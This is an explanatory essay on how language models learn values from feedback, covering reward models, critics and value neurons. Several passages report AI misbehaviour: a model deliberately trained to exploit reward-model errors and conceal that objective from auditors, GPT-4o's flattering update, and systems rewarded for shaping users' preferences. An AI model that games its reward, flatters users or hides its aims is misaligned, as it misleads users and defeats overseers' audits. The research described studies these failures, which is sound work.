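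The researchers then generated many documents that present these errors as real, including paper abstracts, company memos and a food blogger's post about chocolate. Many cite a University of Oxford study that doesn't exist. They trained the model to predict the documents, as in pretraining. Afterwards, the model could describe the errors but exploited them about as rarely as before. Like Bensinger's genie, it didn't act on its knowledge, though here acting on it would have been the bad outcome.

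The researchers then post-trained the model on 47 of the 52 errors. They first used about 70,000 example answers that exploited these errors wherever possible, then applied reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had these errors. They filtered out examples where any of the other five errors could have applied, and exploiting those five did not affect the simulated reward model's scores.

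When the researchers gave the model ordinary chat requests, it also exploited the remaining five errors, substantially more often than before post-training. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain this increase. One of the five errors was a supposed liking for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and nothing in post-training had rewarded such verses.

A further test used errors that weren't in the documents. The researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered error in reward models, such as a preference for pointless blocks of computer code. They then asked about a different article, for instance one on solar panels, and checked whether the answer contained a pointless code block. To rule out the possibility that the model would follow any preference it read about, they repeated the test with articles that attributed the same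 kind of preference to other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. Before post-training, it made almost no difference whose preference the article described. Afterwards, the model was more likely to follow a preference attributed to reward models than one attributed to another group.

When the model reads that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, it produces code blocks. By the carer's test, it is guided by a preference, but that preference comes from the reward model rather than a person.

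When Marks and colleagues left out the invented documents and kept the rest of the training, the model showed much less of this behaviour. In terms of the toy calculation, the documents had already given the learner a compact idea, "rating process", that connected the 47 rewarded habits. Training then tied its behaviour to that idea.

This result counts against premise 3, but it also supports part of Wentworth's argument. He needs a learner to interpret feedback using something it already knows, then extend its behaviour to cases that nobody rewarded. This model did both, although it used the wrong idea to interpret the feedback. A model with a good enough grasp of human values might generalise in the same way from a sample of kind and honest answers.

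But the researchers induced the objective on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often it would arise by accident. They stated the errors outright in their documents, while a real model would have to infer its raters' weaknesses from scattered hints. Their example answers exploited an error at every opportunity, far more often than the 1% in the toy calculation. They generated those answers by prompting the model to exploit the errors, and in 44 of the 70,000 examples they mistakenly left in some of the hidden planning text where the model discussed them.

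In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one relatively more likely. To get high-scoring answers, they told the model that its goal was to maximise the reward model's score.

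The replication partly succeeded. The Llama model came to exploit the held-out errors more often, but on newly reported errors it showed only a small effect that could be chance. The researchers estimated that effect at 11 percentage points for the original Haiku model. They also found an internal feature that was active both when the model exploited quite different errors and when it read the invented documents. This is consistent with one shared mechanism, although the feature also responds to chemistry.

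When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the held-out errors less than before. They suspect their filter failed to remove some answers that could have exploited a held-out error but didn't, so the model learned to avoid it. Whatever the reason, what a model learns from feedback evidently depends on the training method as well as the feedback and what the model already knows.

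Marks and colleagues also tested whether anyone could tell what their model was doing, having trained it to conceal its objective. They asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. The three teams with access to the training data found the invented documents, one of them after 90 minutes. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, spent more than 70 researcher-hours, noticed fewer than 15% of the odd behaviours and never found the cause. Concealment made the task artificially hard, but the fourth team was in much the same position as Wentworth's developers, who try a system, watch what it does and keep it if it seems all right.

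### When the surface fits as well as the value

The sycophancy experiment concerns the upper edge of the window, where a learner knows too much about its raters. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the lower edge, where the feedback doesn't distinguish values from something simpler.

One example is a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options. These doctors all happen to be in family medicine. An assistant that understood the patient would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that had picked up the surface pattern would recommend family doctors.

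The benchmark creates such coincidences deliberately. It uses 11 values, including justice, fidelity and avoiding harm, and 20 pairs of surface features, such as formal and informal language. In one case, a user repeatedly chooses between AI tools for legal work. The chosen tool always puts avoiding harm first and adapts to its user. The rejected one always puts correcting past errors first and never adapts. After 5, 20 or 40 such choices, the researchers swap the surface features, so the tool that avoids harm no longer adapts and the other one does. They then ask a language model which tool this user would choose.

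In more than 100,000 trials, nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta chose the option that matched the value only 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Individual models ranged from 23% to 40%, and the larger model did worse in three of five same-family pairs. Explicitly telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning kept mentioning the surface features.

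The number of examples made almost no difference, with 31% after five and 30% after 40. The toy calculation would predict this, because when the value and the surface feature always occur together, every example fits both explanations equally well and the odds don't change. The benchmark therefore measures the starting odds, which for these models were about seven to three in favour of the surface feature.

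That is a difficulty for Wentworth's argument, which depends on values being an easy explanation for the learner to reach. The models had the concepts, since they could generally match the options to the values when the researchers told them which values were at stake. But they failed to infer from the user's choices that the user was acting on a value.

It is less clear that they were wrong. A user who has picked the adaptive tool 40 times out of 40 may well like adaptive tools, and nothing in the examples shows otherwise. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the choice that fits the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. When they checked their materials with people who had been told which value the user cared about, those people picked the option that fitted it 91% of the time. It is hard to say how bad 30% is without knowing how people do when they have to work out the value from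 the choices alone.

The benchmark also tests learning in context, where models read the examples in a prompt while their weights stay fixed. Post-training changes the weights, using far more data, and might favour different explanations. The nine models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now well behind the strongest systems. The result is best taken as a warning that models won't necessarily infer values from examples when a more superficial explanation fits equally well.

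If a system might be treating a liking for good explanations as a liking for family doctors, developers can add comparisons in which a surgeon explains well and a family doctor doesn't. The same remedy would work against raters' predictable errors, since correctly labelled examples of those errors would count in favour of "values". But to label them correctly, somebody has to notice what the raters missed.

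## Reward models: preferences learned as a score

A reward model scores answers in place of human raters because reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than people could read. It learns from the raters' judgments, so its scores also reflect anything they missed.

### From choices to a score

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to refuse her brother a loan. Answer A is kind and firm, and answer B is a lecture on budgeting. A rater picks A. The reward model takes the request and one answer as input and outputs a number, so the two answers get scores r(A) and r(B). Developers need a rule that connects these scores to the rater's choice, and they usually use the Bradley–Terry rule:

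P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher and 88% if A scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to maximize the predicted probability of the choices people made. If A leads by 2 points and the rater picks A, the scores barely move, because that choice already had a predicted probability of 88%. If the rater picks B, training pushes the scores in the other direction about seven times as strongly.

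The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave them unchanged. A high score therefore means only that raters would probably choose the answer over the alternatives, not that the answer is good. If both answers about the loan were bad advice, the better-phrased one would still score higher.

### From a score to a policy

Developers then train the policy to write answers that score well. They also penalise it for moving away from the model they started with, because the reward model learned from fairly ordinary answers and its scores for strange ones are little better than guesses. The policy π maximises

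average r − λ × KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use in their study of where scores come from:

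π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z.

Here y is an answer, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Take two answers that are equally likely at first, with r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 0, and set λ to 1. If the policy doesn't change, it earns an average reward of 0.5 and pays no penalty. If it always writes A, it earns 1 but pays 0.69, which leaves 0.31. The best it can do is write A 73% of the time, which earns 0.73 and costs 0.11, leaving 0.62. Smaller penalties push it further:

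| λ | Probability of A, if it started at 50% | Probability of A, if it started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

Suppose the starting model favours neither answer. With λ = 1, the policy writes A exactly as often as raters would choose it. With λ = 0.1, a moderate preference among raters makes the policy almost certain to write the answer they prefer. If the starting model would never write an answer, the policy never writes it either, however high its score.

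The formula also works in reverse, so developers can use the policy and the starting model to calculate, up to a constant, the reward for which that policy would be the best solution. Direct preference optimisation uses this to train the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still relies on the comparisons meaning what developers take them to mean.

Reward models remain a standard part of post-training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls reinforcement learning from human feedback the dominant way of training on human preferences, and describes direct preference optimisation as increasingly popular and feedback from AI models as a major new trend. But the company methods it examines date mostly from 2022 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about what laboratories do now. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes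 a mixture of reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules and whether users like the answer, but does not give their weights. It is therefore still unclear how much of a leading model's behaviour in 2026 comes from learned preference scores rather than checkable tasks or written principles.

On the reward model account, a policy trained this way fulfils people's preferences because the score measures them. The score does so only if raters' choices show how good the answers are, the raters represent the right people, there is a settled preference to measure, and the score comes from the raters' choices alone. Even then, the policy might not pursue what the score measures.

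### What a choice reveals

Developers who learn rewards from comparisons usually assume that people choose the option that delivers more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, think people instead judge how good the decisions were. Their example compares two clips of a vehicle that loses a point for each step it takes across a grid. Both clips last two steps, so both earn −2, and the usual assumption predicts an even split. But most people would surely prefer the clip in which the vehicle takes the best route to the one in which its moves leave it 4 points worse off than it could have been.

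Knox and colleagues call this shortfall *regret*. For an action *a* in situation *s*,

regret = V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

where V*(s) is the most reward the vehicle can expect from that situation, and Q*(s, a) is the most it can expect once it has taken that action. The clips have regrets of 0 and 4. If we put regret into the Bradley–Terry rule in place of reward, with less regret counting as better, the predicted split is 98 to 2. In earlier work, the group had found that regret predicted real people's choices better than reward did.

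If people do judge by regret, a model trained on their choices has learned an *advantage function*, which is regret with the sign reversed. This function scores how good a decision was given everything that could follow, so it already includes estimates of future reward like a critic's.

Mistaking this function for a reward does surprisingly little harm. The best action in any situation has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative one, so a policy that maximises the total still picks the best action. But small errors in the learned function can cause problems. If the learned values around a loop add up to slightly more than zero, the policy can repeat the loop forever and never finish. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the policy will hurry to finish even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations on small grids and compared treating the learned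 function as a reward with taking the action it scored highest. The results differed in only 75 runs, and this explanation correctly predicted the better approach in 73 of them.

For chatbots, the distinction mostly disappears from the code, because developers usually treat each answer as a complete task with nothing after it. It still matters for what the score means. A rater who compares two replies to someone in distress has to guess how the conversation would continue, and a wrong guess goes into the score as if it were a preference. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, a rater may prefer confident answers because she thinks they calm people down. The policy then earns reward for confidence whether or not it calms anyone.

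A different remedy is to change how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers the rules of a delivery game and asked them to compare routes. They showed some volunteers each route's reward or regret (about 40 people per group) and trained others to work out one of these figures themselves (10 per group). Both methods moved people's choices towards the figure they had been shown or taught. Changing only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes, moved choices a little towards reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect.

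Training people to calculate regret in one game didn't carry over to a different one, apparently because the training tired them out. But people without this training still followed regret more closely than people trained to use reward followed reward. This supports Knox's view of how people naturally judge, although the groups were small and the task was a toy game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people sometimes override their own judgement when they know their answers will train a system. A comparison is therefore more like a survey answer than a direct measurement of what someone wants, and the wording of the question affects it.

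### Whose preferences the score records

Even an honest, well-worded survey needs the right respondents. Coyne, a philosopher, distinguishes three reasons a developer might listen to raters, which lead to different ways of running the process.

Raters may extend the developer's own judgement to more cases than its staff have time to assess, in which case a rater who disagrees with the developer has made a mistake. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT states that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers picked raters partly for agreeing with them, and treated agreement below 75% as a reason to reject an applicant.

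Raters may instead supply *evidence* about a fact, such as whether some advice is dangerous, or about what a community thinks. Anthropic's early work came closer to this, since it mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Or raters may have *authority*, like members of a jury, because they represent the people the system will affect. Jury learning, for example, lets a developer choose which groups decide whether a comment is toxic, and in what proportions. A developer who relies on raters' authority can't discard their answers for being unusual, since those answers are part of the decision.

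Coyne argues that mixing these roles carelessly spoils the data. OpenAI told its raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying by whose standard. One rater might apply company policy while another applied her own sense of harm. Coyne thinks such confusion may partly explain why raters often disagree. Careless mixing also lets a company claim to be following the public while it keeps control of the answers. He recommends splitting the task and choosing the right kind of rater for each part. A developer could ask doctors whether medical advice is accurate and a representative sample of the public whether a joke is offensive.

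The person using the system has none of the three roles. If an old woman asks a chatbot whether to move into a care home, a score built on extension reflects what the developer would like the chatbot to say, and one built on authority reflects what a representative group would decide. Either score might lead to a good answer, but neither measures her preference. The policy has to learn from the raters' comparisons that a good answer depends on what the particular user wants, and the raters are also guessing what that is.

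### People who disagree and people who change

The Bradley–Terry rule treats disagreement between people as chance. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a short answer to some question and 40% always prefer a detailed one. The two answers' scores will differ by about 0.41, just as they would if everyone chose the short answer at random 60% of the time. With λ = 0.1 and a starting policy that writes each answer equally often, the trained policy will write the short answer 98% of the time, so the people who prefer detail will almost never get it. A larger penalty of λ = 1 lowers that share to 60%, but the policy still doesn't match answers to people.

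A reward model can account for differences in what people want when their requests show those differences. Its input includes the request, so it can learn to score long answers higher for people who ask for detail. When people who want different things write the same request, the input doesn't distinguish them.

A harder problem arises when the system changes what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes it by adding a second moving part to the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning. Normally an action changes the state of the world, *s*, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Here a person's current preferences, θ, can change as well. The model gives the probability

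T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

that action *a* will lead to a new state s′ and new preferences θ′. The same event can then receive one score under the old preferences and a different one under the new.

The old woman whom a dishonest salesman talked into wanting a stairlift might have rated it 0 before his visit and 8 afterwards. A system rewarded according to feedback given after a conversation is in the salesman's position, because it has just been talking to the person who gives the feedback. The 2024 paper concludes that existing alignment methods may systematically reward such questionable influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the same incentive in recommender systems, which can gain by moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

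*Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that checking whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences can't tell us whether it respects their agency or gets its way by shaping what they want. But a system shouldn't always go by the earlier preferences either. If a neighbour tells the old woman that the salesman is a swindler, her wishes will change for the better, and the system shouldn't ignore that. The right response depends on how her preferences changed, for example whether she learned something true, and the score doesn't contain that information.

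### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that had been trained partly on a separate score that users could influence. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

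OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers higher, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". So it appears that one learned score had limited flattery and another had contributed to it. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It had also changed how the model used new data and its memory of past conversations, so the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

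OpenAI's checks failed for a similar reason. The new model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The trial couldn't have caught the fault because, like the new training signal, it measured what people liked at the time.

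In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people come to regret. But it could make influence on preferences harder to detect, because a system rewarded for users' satisfaction over months would have time to change what satisfies them.

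### What the score inherits from pretraining

A reward model learns from people's judgments, but because it usually starts out as a language model, it also keeps much of what that model had already learned. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading openly available reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer.

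In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model had scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one had scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The researchers tested whether this pattern was general, using 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing ever, and lists of words that psychologists had sorted by meaning. *Agency* words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals, while *communion* words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

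Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, but were easier to see at the top of the list. The ten answers that Gemma-based models scored highest included, on average, five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

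The language models that the reward models were built from had the same leanings, even before post-training. Christian and colleagues also used the formula above in reverse to calculate the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. In all 21 pairs they tried, that reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

They then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed early but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. With about 100,000, this gap largely disappeared, but models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. A pair of reward models from another group still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group had used a method designed to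 preserve some of the original language model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

One-word answers are a narrow test, and nobody has shown that these leanings change the advice a chatbot gives. The leanings could matter where the raters' comparisons offer little guidance. If an old woman is deciding between her own house and a flat near her daughter, a leaning towards freedom or love might decide which answer scores higher, even though it reflects neither her preferences nor the raters'. The penalty in the policy's training adds to the effect, because it also keeps the policy close to a pretrained model.

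This partly supports Wentworth's hope that training can build on what a network has already learned about values. What the network learned in pretraining persists and affects how it generalizes from human feedback. But Llama and Gemma generalize differently where that feedback leaves gaps, so developers can't assume that what a network learns in pretraining is simply "human values".

### Does the policy pursue the score?

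Even a perfect reward model might not give the policy the right goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a system from outside, by strengthening whatever led to the reward. He thinks people misunderstand this when they picture a trained system as trying to get reward.

Turner's example is a robot whose owner presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes that were active beforehand, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button exists and that pressing it would change its behaviour. He sees no reason for the robot to press it, because training strengthened picking up rubbish, not thinking about buttons. Pressing it would also turn the robot into one that presses buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

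Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the bin always stood in a blue room, training would select equally for getting to blue rooms. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim. Mathematical proofs that some algorithms find the highest reward don't settle the matter either, because they assume that the system tries everything. A person who never tries cocaine doesn't become addicted to it, however rewarding it would have been.

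Reassuringly, a policy trained on a flawed score may not seek out the flaws, because training may have strengthened ordinary helpfulness instead. The worry is that even an accurate score doesn't necessarily produce a policy that cares about what the score measures. The formula for the best policy describes how often it would write each answer, but not its reasons for writing it. A policy that cared about users and one that meant to swindle them would earn the same reward if they gave the same answers throughout training.

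The blue room example is less convincing for language models. A robot might do all its work in one room, but post-training covers a huge variety of requests, and a high score is one of the few things the successful answers share. Turner acknowledged that broad training might strengthen thoughts about reward for this reason, but added that it selects equally for doing the tasks themselves.

Turner's argument also works best when the system doesn't think about reward early in training. Language models have read about reward long before reinforcement learning begins, and he wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed this case. An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that it matters. They trained a model to exploit its reward model's supposed errors, and what the model had read about those errors helped turn rewarded habits into a more general aim. Turner has since said that he underestimated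 this possibility. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

Other critics reject the argument more broadly. The online question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The dispute is partly about words, because an algorithm can adjust a policy to raise reward without the policy itself aiming at reward. It is also partly about which systems Turner's argument covers. In 2023 he added a note limiting it to methods that adjust a policy directly, without using a model of the world to plan. A system that predicts the reward from each plan and carries out the plan with the highest prediction does choose its actions by expected reward.

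## Critics: values as estimates of future reward

A system that chooses plans by their expected reward needs a critic to predict that reward. Unlike a reward model, which scores a finished answer, a critic can estimate the reward at any point before the answer is complete. Seth Herd hopes to read and edit an AI system's goals through its critic. Whether this is possible depends on how the critic's estimates form and how far they control behaviour.

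### How a critic learns

For a situation *s*, a perfect critic would output the average of all the reward that follows, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = average of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …).

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the step after that, and so on. The discount, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, each extra step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth.

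A real critic starts with poor guesses and corrects them using its *prediction error*,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is the reward that has just arrived plus the value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one. When things turn out better than the critic predicted, δ is positive and V(s) goes up. When they turn out worse, V(s) goes down.

Suppose a hungry mouse is in a cage with a red light. The light comes on at unpredictable moments, and a food pellet worth 1 always follows. The light's value starts at 0, each trial closes half the gap between the prediction and the outcome, and there is no discounting (γ = 1).

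| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | Error when the light comes on | Error when the food arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

On the first trial, the prediction error occurs entirely when the food arrives, but by the tenth it occurs almost entirely when the light comes on. If the experimenter then withholds the food, the error is about −1 and the light loses half its value.

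Animals' brains do something similar. As Herd describes in *Human preferences as RL critic values*, when a light comes on exactly three seconds before each food pellet, a mouse gradually releases more dopamine at the light and less at the food. If food follows the light only half the time, the light produces about half as much dopamine.

The prediction error also trains the actor. If the mouse presses a lever that turns on the light, the error is immediately positive and makes the mouse more likely to press the lever again, even though the food is still seconds away. This makes critics useful for long tasks, where the real reward may come only at the end.

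### From food pellets to freedom

Herd proposes that the same machinery handles everything people care about. He suggests that when people say they value freedom, their concept of freedom triggers dopamine as the red light does for the mouse. The neuroscientist Read Montague made a similar case in a popular book, arguing that people's ability to treat almost anything as a reward is their superpower. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* reports that Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder, has likewise compared emotions to a value function. It calls the comparison reasonable but adds that emotions carry more information than a single number.

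The evidence is suggestive at best. When people receive money or social rewards, brain scans show activity that matches dopamine release. Monkeys release dopamine when they are about to learn how much water is coming, even if knowing won't get them more. But most of the good experiments involve animals and rewards a few seconds away, and Herd accepts that no direct data show how the system handles abstract ideas. He also mentions a finding that doesn't fit the mathematics well. Four pellets produce a large dopamine response in an animal that has never had more than four, but only about 40% of that response in one that has recently had ten. People may therefore not be maximising any single quantity.

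Herd's proposal for AI doesn't depend on all of this being true of people, since developers could build such a critic anyway. Suppose a system understands the world well and has a critic that rates whatever the system is thinking about. Developers ask the system to think about human flourishing, which activates its representation of that concept. They then strengthen the connections from the active representation to the critic, which Herd describes as pressing a "set value to max" button. The critic should then rate plans highly when they involve human flourishing.

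Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would learn as the brain does, described much the same idea in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023). He asks readers to imagine hearing the person they most admire say that the moon is wonderful. If sufficiently impressed, they might start gazing at it, collecting moon-themed trading cards and applying to be an astronaut, and they would certainly object to a villain's plan to blow it up. Changing the value they place on one concept, the moon, changes the value they place on every plan that involves it.

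In the simplest version of this, the value of a plan is a weighted average of the values of its parts. Suppose a system gives "human flourishing" a value of 0.1 and "making a sale" a value of 0.5. Selling an old woman a stairlift she doesn't need is 80% about the sale and 0% about flourishing, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Fitting her a handrail is 70% about flourishing and 10% about a sale, so it scores (0.7 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.12, and the system sells her the stairlift. If developers raise the value of flourishing to 1, the handrail scores 0.75 and the system chooses it, even though the developers never explained what flourishing is or mentioned handrails.

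The plan therefore tries to connect behaviour by hand to a concept the system has already learned, a connection Wentworth hoped training might make by luck. Byrnes called the plan mediocre because he had no strong reason to think it would work, though he had no strong reason to think it wouldn't. Herd was keener, and in *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* he listed it as one of two neglected plans that he had found no compelling argument against, while still putting the chance of disaster from AI at roughly 50%.

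The plan works only if the system has a separate critic that governs what the system does. Developers also have to find the right concept among the critic's inputs and change the value the critic assigns to it, after the system has understood the concept but before people lose control of the system.

### Is there a critic to edit?

As far as Herd knew when he wrote, the most powerful systems trained by reinforcement learning all had critics. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, uses one while it plays. It looks a limited number of moves ahead, and its critic estimates how good the resulting positions are. It uses those estimates to choose its move. Herd wasn't sure whether ChatGPT had a critic.

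Early training on human feedback mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method with a critic. In a language model, the critic estimates after every token what score the finished answer will get. Suppose a model is halfway through a maths problem and the critic estimates a 0.6 chance of a right answer. The model then gets a sign wrong, and the estimate drops to 0.1. The error of −0.5 is assigned to the tokens where the mistake happened, so training makes those tokens in particular less likely.

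This precision requires a lot of memory. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) explains that PPO typically keeps four models in memory: the actor, the critic, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting model. Critics for language models are also hard to train reliably. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues attribute this partly to having the critic produce its estimate in a single step.

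A cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drops the critic and has the model answer the same question several times. Each answer's score becomes

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives the right answer a score of about 1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets the same score, so training penalizes the good steps in a wrong answer as much as it penalizes a sign error. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 showed how well GRPO could work.

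In a sense GRPO still estimates value, because the group's average reward is a rough estimate of V for that question. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a result that GRPO implicitly computes a value-like quantity. But the training program calculates this number for one question and then discards it. Nobody could strengthen the connections to it from a concept of human flourishing, because there are none.

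Researchers have since partly returned to critics, because models now work on tasks that take many steps, and answering each one sixteen times takes a lot of computing power. Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few answers. In maths, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic once each update used about 1,000 answers. For agents carrying out long tasks in a computer terminal, GRPO matched that version only at about 2,000 answers, the largest number tried. Wei and colleagues concluded that critics are worth using mainly when computing power is limited. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) describes a critic-based method that needed only one answer per question and did at least as well as a group method that used sixteen.

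Even when training uses a critic, the finished model usually doesn't include it, so users interact with the actor alone. Qi and colleagues point out that developers discard the critic after training, so their method shows the critic the correct answer, which the actor never sees. These papers describe openly published methods, and the largest companies may do something different. But a Herd-style edit to the critic of a typical language model would have to be made during training to affect the model's behaviour.

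How much it could do there depends on a setting called λ, which controls how far the critic's later estimates stand in for the actual result. At λ = 1, with no discounting, the score for a token is

R − V(s),

where R is the reward for the finished answer and V(s) is the critic's estimate just before the token. Suppose developers raise V(s) whenever the text concerns human flourishing. Every token the model could write at that point now scores lower by the same amount, so on average the change favours none of them. The edit makes training noisier but doesn't point it anywhere.

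When λ is below 1, the score also includes the critic's estimates of later situations, so raising an estimate rewards the model for steering towards that situation. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the real reward made up anywhere from about half to almost none of the score for the first token of a long answer.

Engineers, however, regard this influence as a danger. Qi and colleagues found that lowering λ from 1 to just 0.99 could make training unstable, because the critic's errors then affected the policy. Their remedies included keeping the critic's estimates within the range of possible rewards and training it on actual results. The second remedy would also gradually erase a deliberate edit, because training would correct an inflated value for human flourishing like any other error. To make the edit last, developers would have to freeze at least that part of the critic, which would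 make the critic less accurate.

### An estimate of success inside the model

A language model might also form something like a critic within the same network that writes its answers. To look for one, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*) trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, using the model's activations before it began to answer. The probe predicted about as well after they removed over 99% of its inputs. They named the remaining inputs "value neurons", where a neuron is one entry in the list of activations at a given layer.

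To test whether the neurons matter, researchers took a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning on maths and set the top 1% (about 36 of the 3,584 entries) to zero in one layer at a time. The unaltered model solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test. With the value neurons in a single layer zeroed, it averaged 20.3% across the four layers tried, and 1.2% in the worst case. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left the average at 74.6%.

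Zeroing the value neurons in one layer mostly damaged the model's reasoning. Its score on a set of school maths problems fell from 93.0% to 52.8%, while its scores on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points, one up and one down. This is evidence that the researchers had not simply broken the model. But a long calculation can go wrong in many more places than the recall of a single fact, so any damage to early layers might hurt reasoning most.

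Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary. Some of the value neurons may simply be entries with unusually large activations, which could matter for many purposes. A standard method for finding important neurons, unrelated to reward, also did noticeable harm, lowering the average to 65.8%. The value neurons' predictions were also only modestly accurate. Across four models and two tests, they ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong 67% of the time. Ranking by question length alone was right 62% of the time, and for the smallest model it did better than the neurons.

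The researchers also found "dopamine neurons", which track prediction errors. To measure these errors, they had the model finish its answer many times from the end of each paragraph and recorded how the share of right answers changed from one paragraph to the next. One neuron's activity peaked when the model found a crucial step, and dipped when the model made a logical mistake in a problem it had seemed likely to solve. In a further test, three models each wrote four versions of every next step. Their average accuracy was 72.3% when a probe for these signals picked the version, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random.

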